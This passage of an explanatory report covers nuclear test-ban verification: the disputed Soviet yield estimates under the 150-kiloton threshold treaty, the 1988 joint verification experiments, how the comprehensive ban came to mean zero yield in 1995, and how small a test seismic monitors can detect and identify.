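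Green conceded that Soviet compliance was "technically plausible", because nobody could disprove it scientifically, but he considered it very unlikely given Soviet military needs and Moscow's conduct under other treaties. Motive and past conduct are reasonable to consider when the measurements are unclear. But relying on them meant that people who disagreed about the Soviet leadership could reach different conclusions from the same seismic record, which a clear numerical limit is supposed to prevent.

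The administration took this reasoning further in June 1988. William Burns, director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told a House committee that the government wanted to verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt. "Right now we don't have that," he said, and gave this as the reason for calling Soviet violations likely. But failure to prove that a state is complying does not make a violation likely, and Van der Vink and Paine object that Burns was treating measurement uncertainty almost as evidence of guilt.

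### Why legal tests can read above the limit

Random error raises a yield estimate as often as it lowers it, so about half of all tests at exactly 150 kt will have estimates above the limit, however accurate the method. A monitor should therefore expect some estimates slightly above the limit from a state that tests right up to it.

A long series of legal tests can also produce a few readings well above the limit. The Office of Technology Assessment calculates that if a state carries out 20 tests at 150 kt and the monitor's yield estimates are uncertain by a factor of two, there is a 92 percent chance that at least one test will read 225 kt or more. If the uncertainty is a factor of 1.3, the chance falls to about 2.5 percent. A reading of 225 kt is therefore weak evidence of a violation unless the test site has been calibrated, which reduces the uncertainty enough to make such a reading strong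 evidence.

The agency compares the problem to enforcing a speed limit of 55 miles per hour. A reading of 160 kt is like a radar reading of 58.7 mph. Police do not normally ticket drivers at that speed, but they do above 65 mph. By that standard, a monitor would need a reading of about 180 to 190 kt to conclude that a violation was likely. In practice, the reading needed to prove a violation always exceeds the treaty's limit by some margin.

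The "whoops" clause, which excuses one or two slight, unintended breaches a year, made a violation even harder to prove. It comes from an understanding that the Ford administration sent to the Senate with the treaty in July 1976. Such breaches are still a cause for concern, and either side can request consultations about them.

The understanding gives no figure for "slight" and no test for "unintended". To prove a violation, a government therefore had to show that the yield was above 150 kt and that the excess was either more than slight or deliberate. A state could exploit this by exceeding the limit slightly once or twice a year and calling each case an accident. The Office of Technology Assessment recognises this danger and advises negotiators to choose a limit at which small excesses do not matter much. Small excesses mattered little at 150 kt. Evernden and Marsh concluded that Soviet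 designers would gain no technical advantage from testing at 175 kt instead.

### Testing the whole Soviet record

A single reading could rarely settle the question, so analysts examined the Soviet tests as a group. The Office of Technology Assessment counted more than 200 tests since the treaty was signed in 1974. With a bias correction below 0.35, about ten had a central estimate (the middle of the range of possible yields) above 150 kt. Every estimate was within the scatter expected, at 90 percent confidence, if no test had exceeded 150 kt.

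The agency also found that the same method put about the same number of American tests above 150 kt. This shows what results the method gave for a country that Washington believed was complying. Anyone who took the ten Soviet readings as proof of cheating would have had to conclude that the United States had cheated too. The comparison does not prove that either country complied, since both could have exceeded the limit.

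Ten breaches in roughly a decade would also average about one a year. Even if all ten tests had exceeded the limit, the allowance for accidents could have covered them, provided the excesses were slight, unintended and spread fairly evenly over the years.

The main weakness in this evidence is that it depends on the bias correction. Analysts could reduce that dependence by using surface waves, which mostly avoid the deep rock that causes the bias. Sykes and Cifuentes used them to study Soviet tests from 1976 to 1982 and found that the seven largest were nearly the same size, close to 150 kt. People who believed the Soviet Union was cheating had estimated the yields at 260 to 800 kt.

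Sykes and colleagues later estimated the yields of the six largest explosions in eastern Kazakhstan between 1976 and 1986. They chose a correction that made the P-wave yields agree with the surface-wave yields. The yields averaged 153 kt from P waves alone and 150 kt with surface waves included where available. The highest estimate was for a test on 27 December 1981, at 176 kt from P waves and 161 kt from both combined.

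Evernden and Marsh also rejected the charge of cheating, but their yield estimates were higher. Using a different calibration and a bias correction of 0.45, they estimated that five of the largest tests since 1978 had yields between about 155 and 195 kt, with an average of about 175 kt. Random error does not explain this well, because all five estimates were above 150 kt. Evernden and Marsh suggested that the bias correction might need to be even larger, that the local rock might have strengthened the signals, or that the formula might be slightly wrong. They could not rule out that each test had been somewhat above the limit.

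They also compared the Soviet testing programme with the American one, using a method that did not require surface waves. The United States had published the depths of most of its tests. Because engineers bury larger devices deeper, Evernden and Marsh could estimate the distribution of American yields from a simple rule:

depth in feet = 450 × (yield in kilotons)^(1/3)

They then calculated the distribution of Soviet yields with different bias corrections and looked for the best match to the American distribution. For the first three years of underground testing, a correction of zero implied, oddly, that the Soviet Union had not tested between 10 and 14 kt, where designers commonly test the smaller first stage of a thermonuclear weapon, and had concentrated on 80 to 112 kt. With a correction distinctly above 0.35, the Soviet pattern closely resembled the American one. The comparison assumes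 that designers in both countries worked in similar ways, so it is weaker evidence than a direct measurement, but it points to the same range of corrections as the seismic methods.

Lawrence Livermore did its own statistical studies of how the estimated Soviet yields were distributed. If a state observes a limit and often tests close to it, the estimates should cluster around the limit and fall away above it. The position of the cluster gives an estimate of the limit. Milo Nordyke, who led the laboratory's verification programme, told senators in February 1987 that the studies had found the Soviet Union was observing some yield limit, and that the best estimate of it was consistent with 150 kt.

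The finding that a limit existed is firmer than the finding that it was 150 kt, because only the second depends on the right bias correction. A wrong correction would move the whole cluster up or down without removing it. Livermore had reached a similar view some years earlier. Michael May of the laboratory wrote that internal documents reported "no evidence" of Soviet cheating, and its director, Roger Batzel, repeated that assessment to Congress in 1985. These opinions carry weight because Livermore designed weapons and had little reason to defend a limit on testing them.

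In July 1987 the Soviet Union proposed that American scientists measure explosions at its test site with both CORRTEX and seismic instruments. Seismologists could use the results to correct their estimates of earlier tests as well as later ones. The Office of Technology Assessment points out that a government with large past violations to hide would have been unlikely to make that offer.

### The joint experiments of 1988

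The original protocol called for the two countries to exchange yield data on two past explosions from each geologically distinct part of their test sites, but this exchange still had to wait for ratification. Some senators opposed ratification because they doubted that the United States could measure Soviet yields accurately. The treaty therefore went unratified partly because the United States lacked the data it would have received after ratification.

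Supporters of a total ban had also contributed to the delay. President Carter wanted a comprehensive treaty and saw the threshold treaty as a minor step, so he withdrew it from the Senate. Members of his administration also feared that opponents would attach conditions to the ratification resolution that would make a total ban harder.

The two governments exchanged the data in June 1988, without waiting for ratification. Each provided the yields of five past tests. They also arranged the Joint Verification Experiments, in which each country would set off a nuclear explosion of 100 to 150 kt while scientists from the other measured it on site.

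The Washington Post reported that CORRTEX had measured the first explosion, in Nevada, at 155 to 163 kt, above the treaty limit. Under the headline "American CORRTEX Registers American 'Violation'", the Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismic instruments far from the site had measured 140 kt, the yield the Americans had planned.

The two results are compatible. If the true yield was 140 kt and CORRTEX was accurate to within a factor of 1.3, as its supporters claimed, 95 percent of its readings would fall between about 108 and 182 kt. The State Department said that the test conformed to the limit, and the chief American negotiator, Paul Robinson, called the yield "clearly below" it. American officials thus accepted that a reading above 150 kt need not mean a violation, as critics of the charges against the Soviet Union had argued for years.

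The actual yield is still uncertain from public sources. In a 2005 newspaper interview, Viktor Mikhailov, who had led the Soviet side of the experiment, said the American explosion had reached 180 kt. That would be clearly over the 150-kt limit, but it conflicts with the figure TASS reported at the time.

The second explosion took place at Shagan River on 14 September. The New York Times reported that the American on-site measurement was 115 kt and the Soviet one 122 kt, a difference of about 6 percent. American seismologists now had an independent American measurement of a Soviet test's yield, and the reported figures agreed with the relationship between magnitude and yield that Sykes and his colleagues had already worked out for the site.

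Outsiders could make only limited use of the new information because the US government refused to release the official yields of the joint experiment and of the five earlier Soviet tests. Van der Vink and Paine say that the Soviet government had agreed to their release, but a former American negotiator stated in court that the two sides had never reached an agreement on it. Independent scientists therefore could not check some of the best evidence that the United States held about the country it was accusing.

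In February 1990, President George H. W. Bush's administration softened the accusation in its first report on Soviet compliance. It dropped the phrase "likely violation" and said that "past evidence suggested" a number of Soviet tests had exceeded the limit. The new wording left open the possibility that American analysts had misread the evidence, but the administration did not say the earlier charge had been wrong.

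### Ratification and the charge of delay

Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed new verification protocols on 1 June 1990. These gave each country's inspectors access to the other's test site while crews prepared larger explosions. Inspectors could obtain rock samples, examine the device's container and measure the shock wave close to the explosion. Their measurements would also help calibrate the seismic estimates. The Senate consented unanimously to ratification on 25 September.

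The Senate's resolution supported both continued weapons testing and talks towards a comprehensive ban. The Bush administration said it would not consider further limits until the new arrangements had operated for some time, but it did not say how long. The treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990, about seven weeks after the last Soviet nuclear test, so American inspectors never measured a Soviet test under the new protocol.

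Van der Vink and Paine argue that the dispute over verification had served to delay a total ban. CORRTEX could not find a secret test, so years of negotiation about it did little to prepare for a total ban, under which any test would be secret. Frank Gaffney, who had recently left a senior post in the Defense Department, wrote in 1988 that some American officials saw this limitation as an advantage. They reasoned that the more time the two governments spent on such methods, the easier it would be to resist demands for a total ban. White House officials privately told *Scientific American* much the same.

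The administration's treatment of seismic research also supports the charge. In 1987 members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey install 12 seismic stations in the Soviet Union, and the Soviet government seemed willing to accept them. The White House rejected the plan, while its officials criticised seismologists for having "no hard data" on Soviet tests. The following year the administration told a House committee that comparing data from such stations with CORRTEX results "would serve no practical purpose".

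Another of van der Vink and Paine's examples is less convincing. In 1979 the United States offered to set up a seismic station at Obninsk, near Moscow, then withdrew the offer after the Soviet government accepted it. The American government said that export controls imposed after the Soviet intervention in Afghanistan prevented it from sending the equipment. Jimmy Carter, who favoured a total test ban, was still president.

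The administration answered that its concern about verification was genuine. Seismologists were extrapolating from tests in other kinds of rock, and nobody had independently calibrated the Soviet site, so officials wanted measurements there. They also called ratification with better verification an essential first step before any further limits. The Reagan and Bush administrations openly opposed further limits, which they said were not in the national interest.

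Both accounts can be partly true. Uncertainty about Soviet yields was real until 1988, and it suited people who wanted testing to continue. The rejection of the 12 stations is the hardest thing for the administration to explain, because the stations would have helped supply the missing data. Van der Vink and Paine also point out that the institutions that judged whether a test ban was verifiable opposed further restrictions, a conflict of interest that did not require anyone to act in bad faith.

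The treaty limited yield but did not say how accurately a government had to measure it, and each side also accused the other of changing the standard of proof. Green thought the Carter administration had relaxed the standard with the 1977 correction, while the Office of Technology Assessment describes it becoming stricter. In 1974 officials had accepted an uncertainty of about a factor of 2.5 at 95 percent confidence. By the late 1980s the administration was demanding a factor of 1.3, the accuracy it claimed for CORRTEX, and many observers believed it had chosen the figure for that reason.

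### Later evidence on Soviet yields

Information that appeared after 1988 allowed scientists to re-examine the old charges. In 1991, Sykes wrote *Yields of underground nuclear explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR* for the US Air Force. In it, he recalculated the yields of explosions at Shagan River by averaging estimates from P waves and Lg waves. For 66 explosions above 10 kt, the random uncertainty averaged only a factor of 1.14.

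Sykes also checked yields that Soviet scientists published in 1989 for tests before 1973. He derived a formula from explosions elsewhere in the world, without using the Soviet figures. The published yields of the three largest Soviet explosions were very close to what this formula predicted, so he concluded that the figures were nearly correct. This makes it less likely that Soviet scientists published false yields to mislead foreign monitors.

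By Sykes's estimates, the largest underground explosion at Shagan River had a yield of 193 kt and took place on 23 July 1973, almost three years before the limit applied. If those estimates are right, no later test there came close to the 300 or 400 kt that Green and Agnew described. Sykes had argued for years that the Soviet Union was complying, so he was not neutral, but he used published methods and recordings that other seismologists could examine.

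Russia published an official list of Soviet tests in the 1990s. *General Summary of the Soviet Underground Nuclear Test (UNT) program*, a web page from Columbia University, reproduces much of it, including the total annual yield of explosions at Semipalatinsk. The total rose from 300 kt in 1976 to 960 kt in 1979, while the number of tests rose only from 16 to 20. The average yield increased from about 19 to 48 kt, so Green was right that Soviet tests had become much larger.

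The same figures contradict Green's conclusion about the size of the tests. Two explosions at 150 kt would have accounted for the entire total yield in 1976, so the Soviet Union cannot have been testing regularly at the limit that year. Green counted 15 tests since 1978 that appeared to be substantially above 150 kt, and he put the yields after that year at 300 kt or more. Fifteen tests at 300 kt would have released 4,500 kt, but according to the official figures, all 97 tests at Semipalatinsk from 1978 to 1983 released 3,700 kt.

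These totals come from the successor to the accused government, and independent scientists cannot confirm them directly. The totals are consistent with the seismic evidence that Soviet yields were far smaller than the accusers believed. But the Russian list gives no exact yield for any individual test at Semipalatinsk after 1974, so readers cannot tell from it whether a particular explosion was 145 kt or 165 kt, or whether any small excess was an accident.

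## How did the comprehensive ban come to mean zero, and what counts as zero?

The comprehensive ban came to mean zero in August 1995, about a year and a half after negotiations began. Until then the five recognised nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) bargained in private over how large a test the treaty would allow. They gave up this allowance mainly for political reasons. They also left "nuclear explosion" undefined, so the exact meaning of zero depends on what each government has said.

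### The private thresholds of 1994

When the Conference on Disarmament opened its talks in January 1994, the United States said the result "should not be a threshold treaty". Meanwhile, the five nuclear powers met separately to settle what they called "activities not prohibited". Johnson's *Unfinished Business* (2009), a history of the negotiations, gives the yield limit each power reportedly wanted.

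| State | Public position in 1994 | Limit wanted in private |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A comprehensive ban | 1.8 kg |
| Britain | A ban with an exception for safety tests | About 45 kg |
| Russia | The 1963 ban, extended to underground tests | 10 tons |
| France | A ban with an exception for safety tests | 100 to 300 tons |
| China | No weapon test that releases nuclear energy, but peaceful explosions allowed | No figure given; perhaps 500 tons if there had to be a limit |

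These figures come from reports of closed meetings. Rebecca Johnson followed the talks in Geneva for a group of British organisations, and had earlier coordinated Greenpeace's campaign for a test ban. Another source supports the French figure. In *The comprehensive nuclear test ban*, a review of the 1994 talks written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Arnett wrote that France might insist on 200 tonnes.

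The American figure came from a safety standard for warheads. American officials call a warhead "one-point safe" if an accident, such as a fall or a bullet strike, has less than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a nuclear yield above 1.8 kg (4 pounds) of TNT. They applied the same figure to the treaty and described it as a margin for error. But a rule that allows tests up to 1.8 kg is still a threshold ban, though its threshold is about 80 million times lower than the 1974 threshold.

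The limits differed so much partly because the five nuclear-weapon states had different technology. Other governments believed that American scientists could learn a good deal about weapon design from tests of 1.8 kg, while their own scientists would need larger tests. Each state therefore favoured a limit that would keep testing useful to its own laboratories. The 150 kt limit chosen in 1974 followed much the same logic.

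China's public position sounded the strictest, because it ruled out any release of nuclear energy in a weapon test. The Acronym Institute, which Johnson co-founded, judged in *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1995) that China mainly wanted to block a limit of a few kilograms, which China thought would benefit only the United States. China also wanted to keep the right to peaceful nuclear explosions.

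Britain and France asked for a further exception to let them test the safety of their weapons "in exceptional circumstances". France suggested one such test every five or ten years. The other three nuclear powers and the non-nuclear states opposed this, since nobody could verify that a safety test was not also helping to improve a design. Britain and France withdrew the proposal on 6 April 1995.

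Some non-nuclear states were at first willing to overlook hydronuclear experiments, which release very small amounts of nuclear energy. According to the Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1996), they would do so only if the five nuclear powers agreed among themselves on an extremely low limit. If the five had agreed on a limit in 1994, the treaty might have banned all nuclear explosions on paper while they observed an unwritten threshold.

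### How the thresholds gave way

The American government argued about thresholds before the talks began. *Technical Issues in the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) Ratification Debate* (Péczeli and Goodwin, 2020) reports that American agencies unanimously recommended a limit of 1 kt in April 1993. The Washington Post revealed the plan on the morning senior officials were to discuss it, and senators and campaigners objected. At the meeting, Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary, whose department ran the weapons laboratories, argued for zero, and the Defense Department's representatives deferred to her. The administration then settled on a comprehensive ban, with "zero" defined as a yield of 1.8 kg.

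In March 1995 Australia proposed the general ban on nuclear explosions that the treaty now contains. The United States and Britain supported this text while they still wanted to carry out low-yield tests, which governments then thought the wording allowed. Five months later, governments read the same wording as a ban on all low-yield tests.

Several events in between made a threshold harder to defend politically. On 11 May the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states have promised never to acquire nuclear weapons, extended it indefinitely. As part of the deal, the nuclear powers promised "utmost restraint" in testing. Four days later China exploded a device of roughly 100 kt. On 13 June the new French president, Jacques Chirac, announced up to eight tests in the South Pacific, ending a pause that had begun in 1992. On 18 June the American defence secretary,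 William Perry, acknowledged that his government was considering limits as high as "several hundred tons".

Many non-nuclear states felt deceived. Their main leverage had been the threat to let the Non-Proliferation Treaty lapse or to extend it only for a limited time. They had given that up, and the nuclear powers now seemed to be breaking their side of the bargain. At the end of June, the non-aligned members of the Conference declared that they would not accept tests for any reason, including safety. Johnson writes that by then a 500-ton threshold had no chance in Geneva.

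The French announcement also set off protests around the world. Shoppers in Germany, Japan, Australia and elsewhere boycotted French goods, and news programmes showed people pouring French wine down drains. In July French commandos boarded a Greenpeace ship near the test site, and television stations broadcast the pictures. In the United States, campaigners gathered more than 35,000 letters and messages for the White House and the Energy Department, and 137 members of Congress signed letters asking President Clinton to support a total ban.

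The technical case for small tests was weakening too. Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine, who co-wrote *The Politics of Verification*, argued that such tests could help develop new weapons but added little to the safety of old ones. O'Leary's department had commissioned a panel of 14 experts known as JASON. In findings published on 4 August, the panel similarly concluded that tests below 1 kt would be only marginally useful for keeping existing weapons safe.

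The directors of the American weapons laboratories were reluctant to accept zero. In June the director of Los Alamos still wanted to allow tests up to 1 kt if possible, or at least hydronuclear experiments. In early August officials telephoned the directors, who agreed to support zero if the government paid for a strong scientific programme to maintain the weapons without testing.

France announced its position first. On 9 August a French spokesman confirmed in a radio interview that his government would accept the Australian text and that this meant "zero", with no hydronuclear tests. The next day the French ambassador told the Conference that France wanted a "truly comprehensive prohibition". On 11 August Clinton committed the United States to "a true zero yield ban".

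France went ahead with its test series, but Chirac promised it would be the last. Arnett had written that France would probably not sign unless the treaty allowed tests of up to 200 tonnes or France had finished its own tests first. Chirac chose to finish the tests first, so France gave up less by accepting zero than the announcement might suggest.

Britain followed on 14 September. It depended on the American test site in Nevada, so it had little choice. Its ambassador said the treaty should permit no test explosion involving any release of nuclear energy, "no matter how small". In October Clinton announced, with President Yeltsin beside him, that both supported zero, but Russia did not formally accept the Australian text until 14 May 1996. China had already agreed by the end of March to drop its own phrase about the release of nuclear energy, on the understanding that the Australian text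 meant zero.

### Verification and politics

Both sides in the threshold debate made sound arguments about verification. In 1994 supporters of hydronuclear experiments pointed out that it would be hard to tell what had happened in very small explosions. From early 1995 opponents replied that allowing the experiments would make the treaty harder to check. American scientists carried out such experiments underground at the Nevada test site, so preparations for a legal experiment could look much like preparations for an illegal test.

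If the limit had been chosen for ease of verification, it would probably have been 1 kt. All the American agencies consulted in 1993 were confident that they could verify a 1 kt limit, and the designers of the International Monitoring System aimed for roughly that level. A ban at zero covers experiments far too small for distant instruments to detect. Péczeli and Goodwin note that this increased doubts in the US Senate, which declined to approve ratification in October 1999. Only 48 senators voted in favour, and 67 were needed.

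Zero solved a political problem that no other limit could. China refused to count a yield of 1.8 kg as zero, and the remaining powers could not agree on anything higher. According to the Acronym Institute's 1996 report, Clinton had to choose between a real zero and a limit high enough to satisfy the other nuclear powers. Such a limit would have angered the non-nuclear states whose support the treaty needed. Zero was also the only limit that, at least on paper, did not favour the state with the best instruments.

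Accounts differ on what mattered most. Johnson credits public protest and American campaigners, many of whom were her colleagues. French diplomats have claimed credit for France. Péczeli and Goodwin, whose study comes from the Livermore weapons laboratory, give more weight to the consent of the laboratory directors. Their consent probably made the decision possible, but it does not explain why the change came in the summer of 1995, when the protests and the deadlock in Geneva were at their height.

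The United States and Russia accepted a total ban while keeping the ability to resume testing and a stated reason to withdraw. Clinton attached six conditions, which his administration called safeguards. Under the first five, the United States would fund research on its weapons, keep its laboratories running, maintain the ability to resume testing, and improve its monitoring and intelligence. Under the sixth, the president would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty and test again if officials could no longer certify a critical type of weapon. Russia announced very similar conditions in 1996.

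### What the treaty prohibits

Article I, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), bars each state from carrying out nuclear explosions. Each state must also prevent them in places it controls, and must not cause, encourage or take part in one anywhere.

The treaty does not define "nuclear explosion", as the National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002) points out. In June 1995, India had proposed a definition that covered any release of nuclear energy from assembled or compressed nuclear material. Australian, British and German diplomats publicly derided the proposal. It left the status of some laboratory fusion research unclear, and some negotiators thought any attempt at a definition could backfire. India lost support for it after France, the United States and Britain announced that they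 accepted zero.

When Clinton made his decision, "zero yield" had no precise technical meaning. State Department diplomats, rather than weapons scientists, eventually wrote the American definition. They read the treaty as banning all nuclear explosions that produce a "self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction".

When an atom of uranium or plutonium splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. In a subcritical experiment, too few neutrons do so and the chain reaction dies out. In a supercritical reaction, each generation of splitting atoms is larger than the last. The American reading of the treaty bans supercritical reactions but allows subcritical experiments. Some atoms split and release a little energy even in a subcritical experiment, so "zero yield" means no self-sustaining chain reaction rather than no nuclear energy at all.

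Zero is a different kind of limit from 150 kt or 1.8 kg because it depends on whether a reaction became supercritical, rather than on how large it was. Someone in the room with suitable radiation detectors could in principle tell whether that had happened, but a distant observer could not, because an experiment slightly over the line gives off almost the same outward signals as one slightly under it.

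The table places the main borderline cases according to the American reading and the understandings that the National Academy of Sciences describes.

| Activity | What happens | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Computer simulation | Scientists model an explosion without setting one off | Allowed |
| Hydrodynamic test | Chemical explosives act on a weapon assembly that contains no fissile material | Allowed |
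| Subcritical experiment | Nuclear material is present, but the chain reaction dies out | Allowed |
| Hydronuclear experiment | A brief supercritical reaction releases a very small amount of energy | Banned |
| Peaceful nuclear explosion | A full nuclear explosion serves a civilian purpose | Banned |

Hydronuclear experiments are the hardest case because their nuclear yield may be only a few grams or kilograms of TNT, usually much less than the energy of the chemical explosives in the same experiment. The American proposal of 1994 would have allowed hydronuclear experiments with yields below 1.8 kg. Hydronuclear tests, which are illegal, are also easily confused by name with hydrodynamic tests, which are legal.

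The ban does not cover nuclear reactors, whose chain reactions are controlled, or laboratory research that aims to obtain energy from fusion. After the treaty has been in force for ten years, any party may ask a review conference to consider allowing peaceful nuclear explosions, but a single objection is enough to stop the proposal.

Some states wanted a broader ban. Indonesia proposed banning all testing of nuclear weapons, "whether explosive or not", which would have included computer simulation. Most delegations thought this went beyond the purpose of a test ban, and some feared that verifying such a ban would require extremely intrusive and expensive inspections. The treaty therefore permits weapons research that produces no nuclear yield. Its preamble describes the ban as a constraint on developing new weapons, but the preamble is not binding.

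### Did all five accept the same meaning?

Stephen Ledogar, the chief American negotiator, was asked whether Russia had agreed to ban hydronuclear experiments while leaving hydrodynamic ones legal. He answered with "a categorical 'yes'" and said that the other four nuclear-weapon states had made the same commitment. The Russian ambassador, Grigory Berdennikov, had told the Conference on Disarmament that the treaty would ban nuclear explosions "forever and without any thresholds". His Chinese counterpart, Sha Zukang, also said that the ban would have no threshold.

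These statements rule out allowing explosions up to a set size, such as 10 or 500 tons, but they do not define when an experiment becomes an explosion. A government could sincerely reject all thresholds and still maintain that an energy release equivalent to a few grams of TNT is not an explosion. The British statement leaves less room for that argument because it covers any release of nuclear energy in a test explosion. Ledogar's account supplies the missing definition, but he was describing what other governments had agreed to in partly closed negotiations.

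Critics in Washington doubted that Russia shared the American reading. In the 1999 Senate debate, Senator Jesse Helms said the Russian government had "clearly stated" that hydronuclear testing was permitted. Péczeli and Goodwin also report that Russian weapons experts in the 1990s said anything undetectable was allowed. Their source is an interview with a former director of Livermore, so the evidence is second-hand, and weapons experts do not necessarily speak for their government. But if Russian laboratories did follow that rule, the limit on their experiments would depend on what foreign monitors could detect.

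Supporters of the treaty regard the meaning of zero as settled. Daryl Kimball said in October 2026, in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), that all five powers understand the treaty to ban any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction. In 2016 the five jointly declared that a nuclear test explosion would defeat the treaty's purpose, according to the Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026). That declaration matters because the treaty is not yet in force, but the declaration still leaves open what counts as a test explosion.

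The evidence that countries share a public commitment to zero is stronger than the evidence that they share a technical definition of it. Any difference in definition is too small to matter for a 1 kt test, which everyone would count as an explosion, but it matters for the tiny experiments at issue in recent American accusations against Russia and China.

### Why preparations and test sites stayed legal

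Germany and Sweden wanted the treaty to ban preparations for a nuclear test as well as the test itself. This would have let other states act before an explosion. Many non-nuclear states and campaign groups supported the idea. France, Russia, Britain and the United States opposed it. Australia also opposed it, which surprised many delegates.

Opponents said that inspectors would struggle to distinguish preparations for a test from legitimate work, and that trying would make verification more expensive. Sweden's ambassador, Lars Norberg, admitted the difficulty but thought the treaty should cover at least direct preparations. The difficulty was real, because the same tunnel, instruments and team of scientists might be there for a subcritical experiment or for a nuclear explosion.

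Iran proposed closing the test sites and destroying their equipment. This would have avoided most of the argument about intentions, because any later activity at a closed site would have been easy to notice. Johnson thinks some states also preferred closure because a ban on preparations might have led to intrusive inspections at other nuclear facilities. Algeria, Brazil, Cuba, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, Pakistan and Ukraine were among the states that supported the proposal. The United States refused on the grounds that the sites were also research laboratories. The supporters never proposed treaty text for closing the sites, which made the idea easier to drop.

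The nuclear powers had another reason to resist both proposals. The United States and Russia each accepted zero on the condition that they keep the ability to resume testing, and they could hardly keep it if they closed their test sites or gave up all preparation.

These decisions weaken the argument that a total ban makes cheating harder to hide because test preparations would reveal it. The treaty lets each nuclear power keep a test site in working order and carry out experiments there. In late 1995 the US Department of Energy announced a programme of subcritical experiments in Nevada, and non-aligned states responded by demanding clearer limits on weapons development. Satellite images of activity at a test site can raise suspicion but cannot show that anyone has broken the treaty.

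The word "testing" can cover both legal and illegal work. In autumn 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy already tests the weapons in many ways. Some observers thought Trump meant nuclear explosions and others missile tests, and later statements by his vice president and defence secretary did not clarify which he meant.

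Observers at the sites could remove some of the doubt. The Arms Control Association and other groups proposed voluntary measures of this kind in 2005, but some governments called the idea premature. In June 2023 the US National Nuclear Security Administration suggested a more specific arrangement, quoted in Tri-Valley CAREs' *Advancing the CTBT and Defending the De Facto Nuclear Test Moratorium* (2023). States would use radiation detectors to monitor each other's subcritical experiments and confirm that they complied with the treaty. In October 2026 Kimball was still urging the nuclear powers to hold technical talks on such measures.

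## How small a nuclear test can monitors detect and identify?

Monitors can confidently recognise an underground nuclear explosion of about 500 tons or more anywhere in the world, and they can detect much smaller ones near the known test sites. The International Monitoring System (IMS) also records many tiny events whose cause analysts cannot determine.

### Noticing an event and showing that it was nuclear

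Detecting a test means noticing that a seismic event occurred and working out where, while identifying it means showing that the event was a nuclear explosion. Both are harder for smaller explosions, but identification is usually the harder of the two.

Detection depends largely on background noise. Wind, ocean waves and traffic constantly shake the ground, and a station can detect an explosion only if the explosion's seismic waves stand out from that shaking. In July 1985, instruments in Norway recorded a 250-ton explosion at Semipalatinsk, 3,800 km away, with a signal about 30 times as strong as the noise. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that with enough stations inside the Soviet Union, monitors could detect events of almost any size.

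The trouble with small explosions is that so many other events look similar. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), an expert committee's update of the National Academy of Sciences study of 2002, counts about 21 seismic events a day above magnitude 4. The number rises about tenfold for each unit that the magnitude falls. For small explosions in rock that transmits waves well, the committee uses this formula:

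m_b = 4.45 + log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

An analyst looking for a 1 kt test has to consider about 7 events a day of that size or larger. The number rises to about 75 for a 100-ton test and about 750 for a 10-ton test.

Location and depth rule out most of these events. In the Soviet Union, over 90 percent were too deep or in an implausible place for an explosion. For the rest, analysts compare different kinds of wave. An explosion produces mainly P waves. In an earthquake, two blocks of crust slide past each other, producing strong surface waves and strong S waves, which move the ground at right angles to their direction of travel. An event with strong P waves and weak surface waves is therefore suspicious.

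This comparison can fail for small events because their surface waves are too weak to distinguish from background noise. The CTBTO's data centre uses a rule based on this kind of comparison to remove obvious earthquakes from one of the lists it sends to governments. North Korea's nuclear tests of 2006 and 2009 came close to meeting that rule, and the organisation adopted a new one in 2010.

Chemical explosions are harder to rule out than earthquakes because they produce much the same waves as nuclear ones. Mining companies use several million tons of explosives a year. They usually fire a large blast as a series of smaller ones about 0.2 seconds apart, which leaves a recognisable pattern in the waves. But some legal blasts lack this pattern, so its absence does not prove that an explosion was nuclear.

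The best proof that an explosion was nuclear is radioactive material. Xenon, a gas that reacts with almost nothing, can seep through cracks in the rock for weeks after a nuclear explosion, and some IMS stations sample the air for its radioactive forms. If the rock traps the gas, or the wind carries it away from the stations, governments may know that an explosion took place but be unable to show that it was nuclear.

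### From the 1988 limits to the monitoring system

In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment sorted possible test limits into four levels. Its judgements took into account that the Soviet Union might try hard to hide its tests.

| Level | Judgement in 1988 |
|---|---|
| Above 10 kt | Stations outside the Soviet Union could monitor tests with high confidence, and no way of hiding one was credible |
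| From 1–2 kt to 10 kt | Monitors would need stations inside the country and treaty rules on large chemical explosions |
| Below 1–2 kt | A dense internal network might detect muffled tests, but nobody had shown that analysts could identify them |
| Total ban | Some tests would always be too small to monitor with high certainty |

Most experts thought a good network of seismic stations inside the Soviet Union could monitor a limit of about 5 kt, though estimates ranged from 1 to 10 kt. They disagreed partly about seismology and partly about what access the Soviet Union would grant and how much confidence the United States needed.

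The IMS has since given every signatory access to a worldwide network. The plan includes 170 seismic stations, 11 stations for underwater sound, 60 for very low-frequency sound in the air and 80 for radioactive material, supported by 16 laboratories. Only three stations had passed the CTBTO's technical checks by October 2000, but the CTBTO (2026) counted 307 certified facilities in February 2026. Explosions of about a ton are detectable in the atmosphere or under water, so a state that wanted to hide a test would almost certainly hold it underground.

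Seismologists have also learned to use waves recorded within about 1,600 km of an event. These waves are harder to interpret because they travel through the most varied part of the Earth, but they keep the high frequencies that fade over longer distances. In some regions, analysts can now tell explosions of only a few tons from earthquakes by comparing high-frequency P and S waves. Where stations are close enough, they can identify explosions almost as small as the smallest they can detect. The method works less well where rock absorbs S waves, as in parts of the Middle East.

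The National Research Council's table of detection limits shows how much the smallest detectable yield depends on geography. It lists the yields that the main seismic stations operating in 2007 would detect 90 percent of the time.

| Area | Magnitude | Yield where rock transmits waves well | Yield where rock transmits waves poorly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole world | 3.8 | 220 tons | 560 tons |
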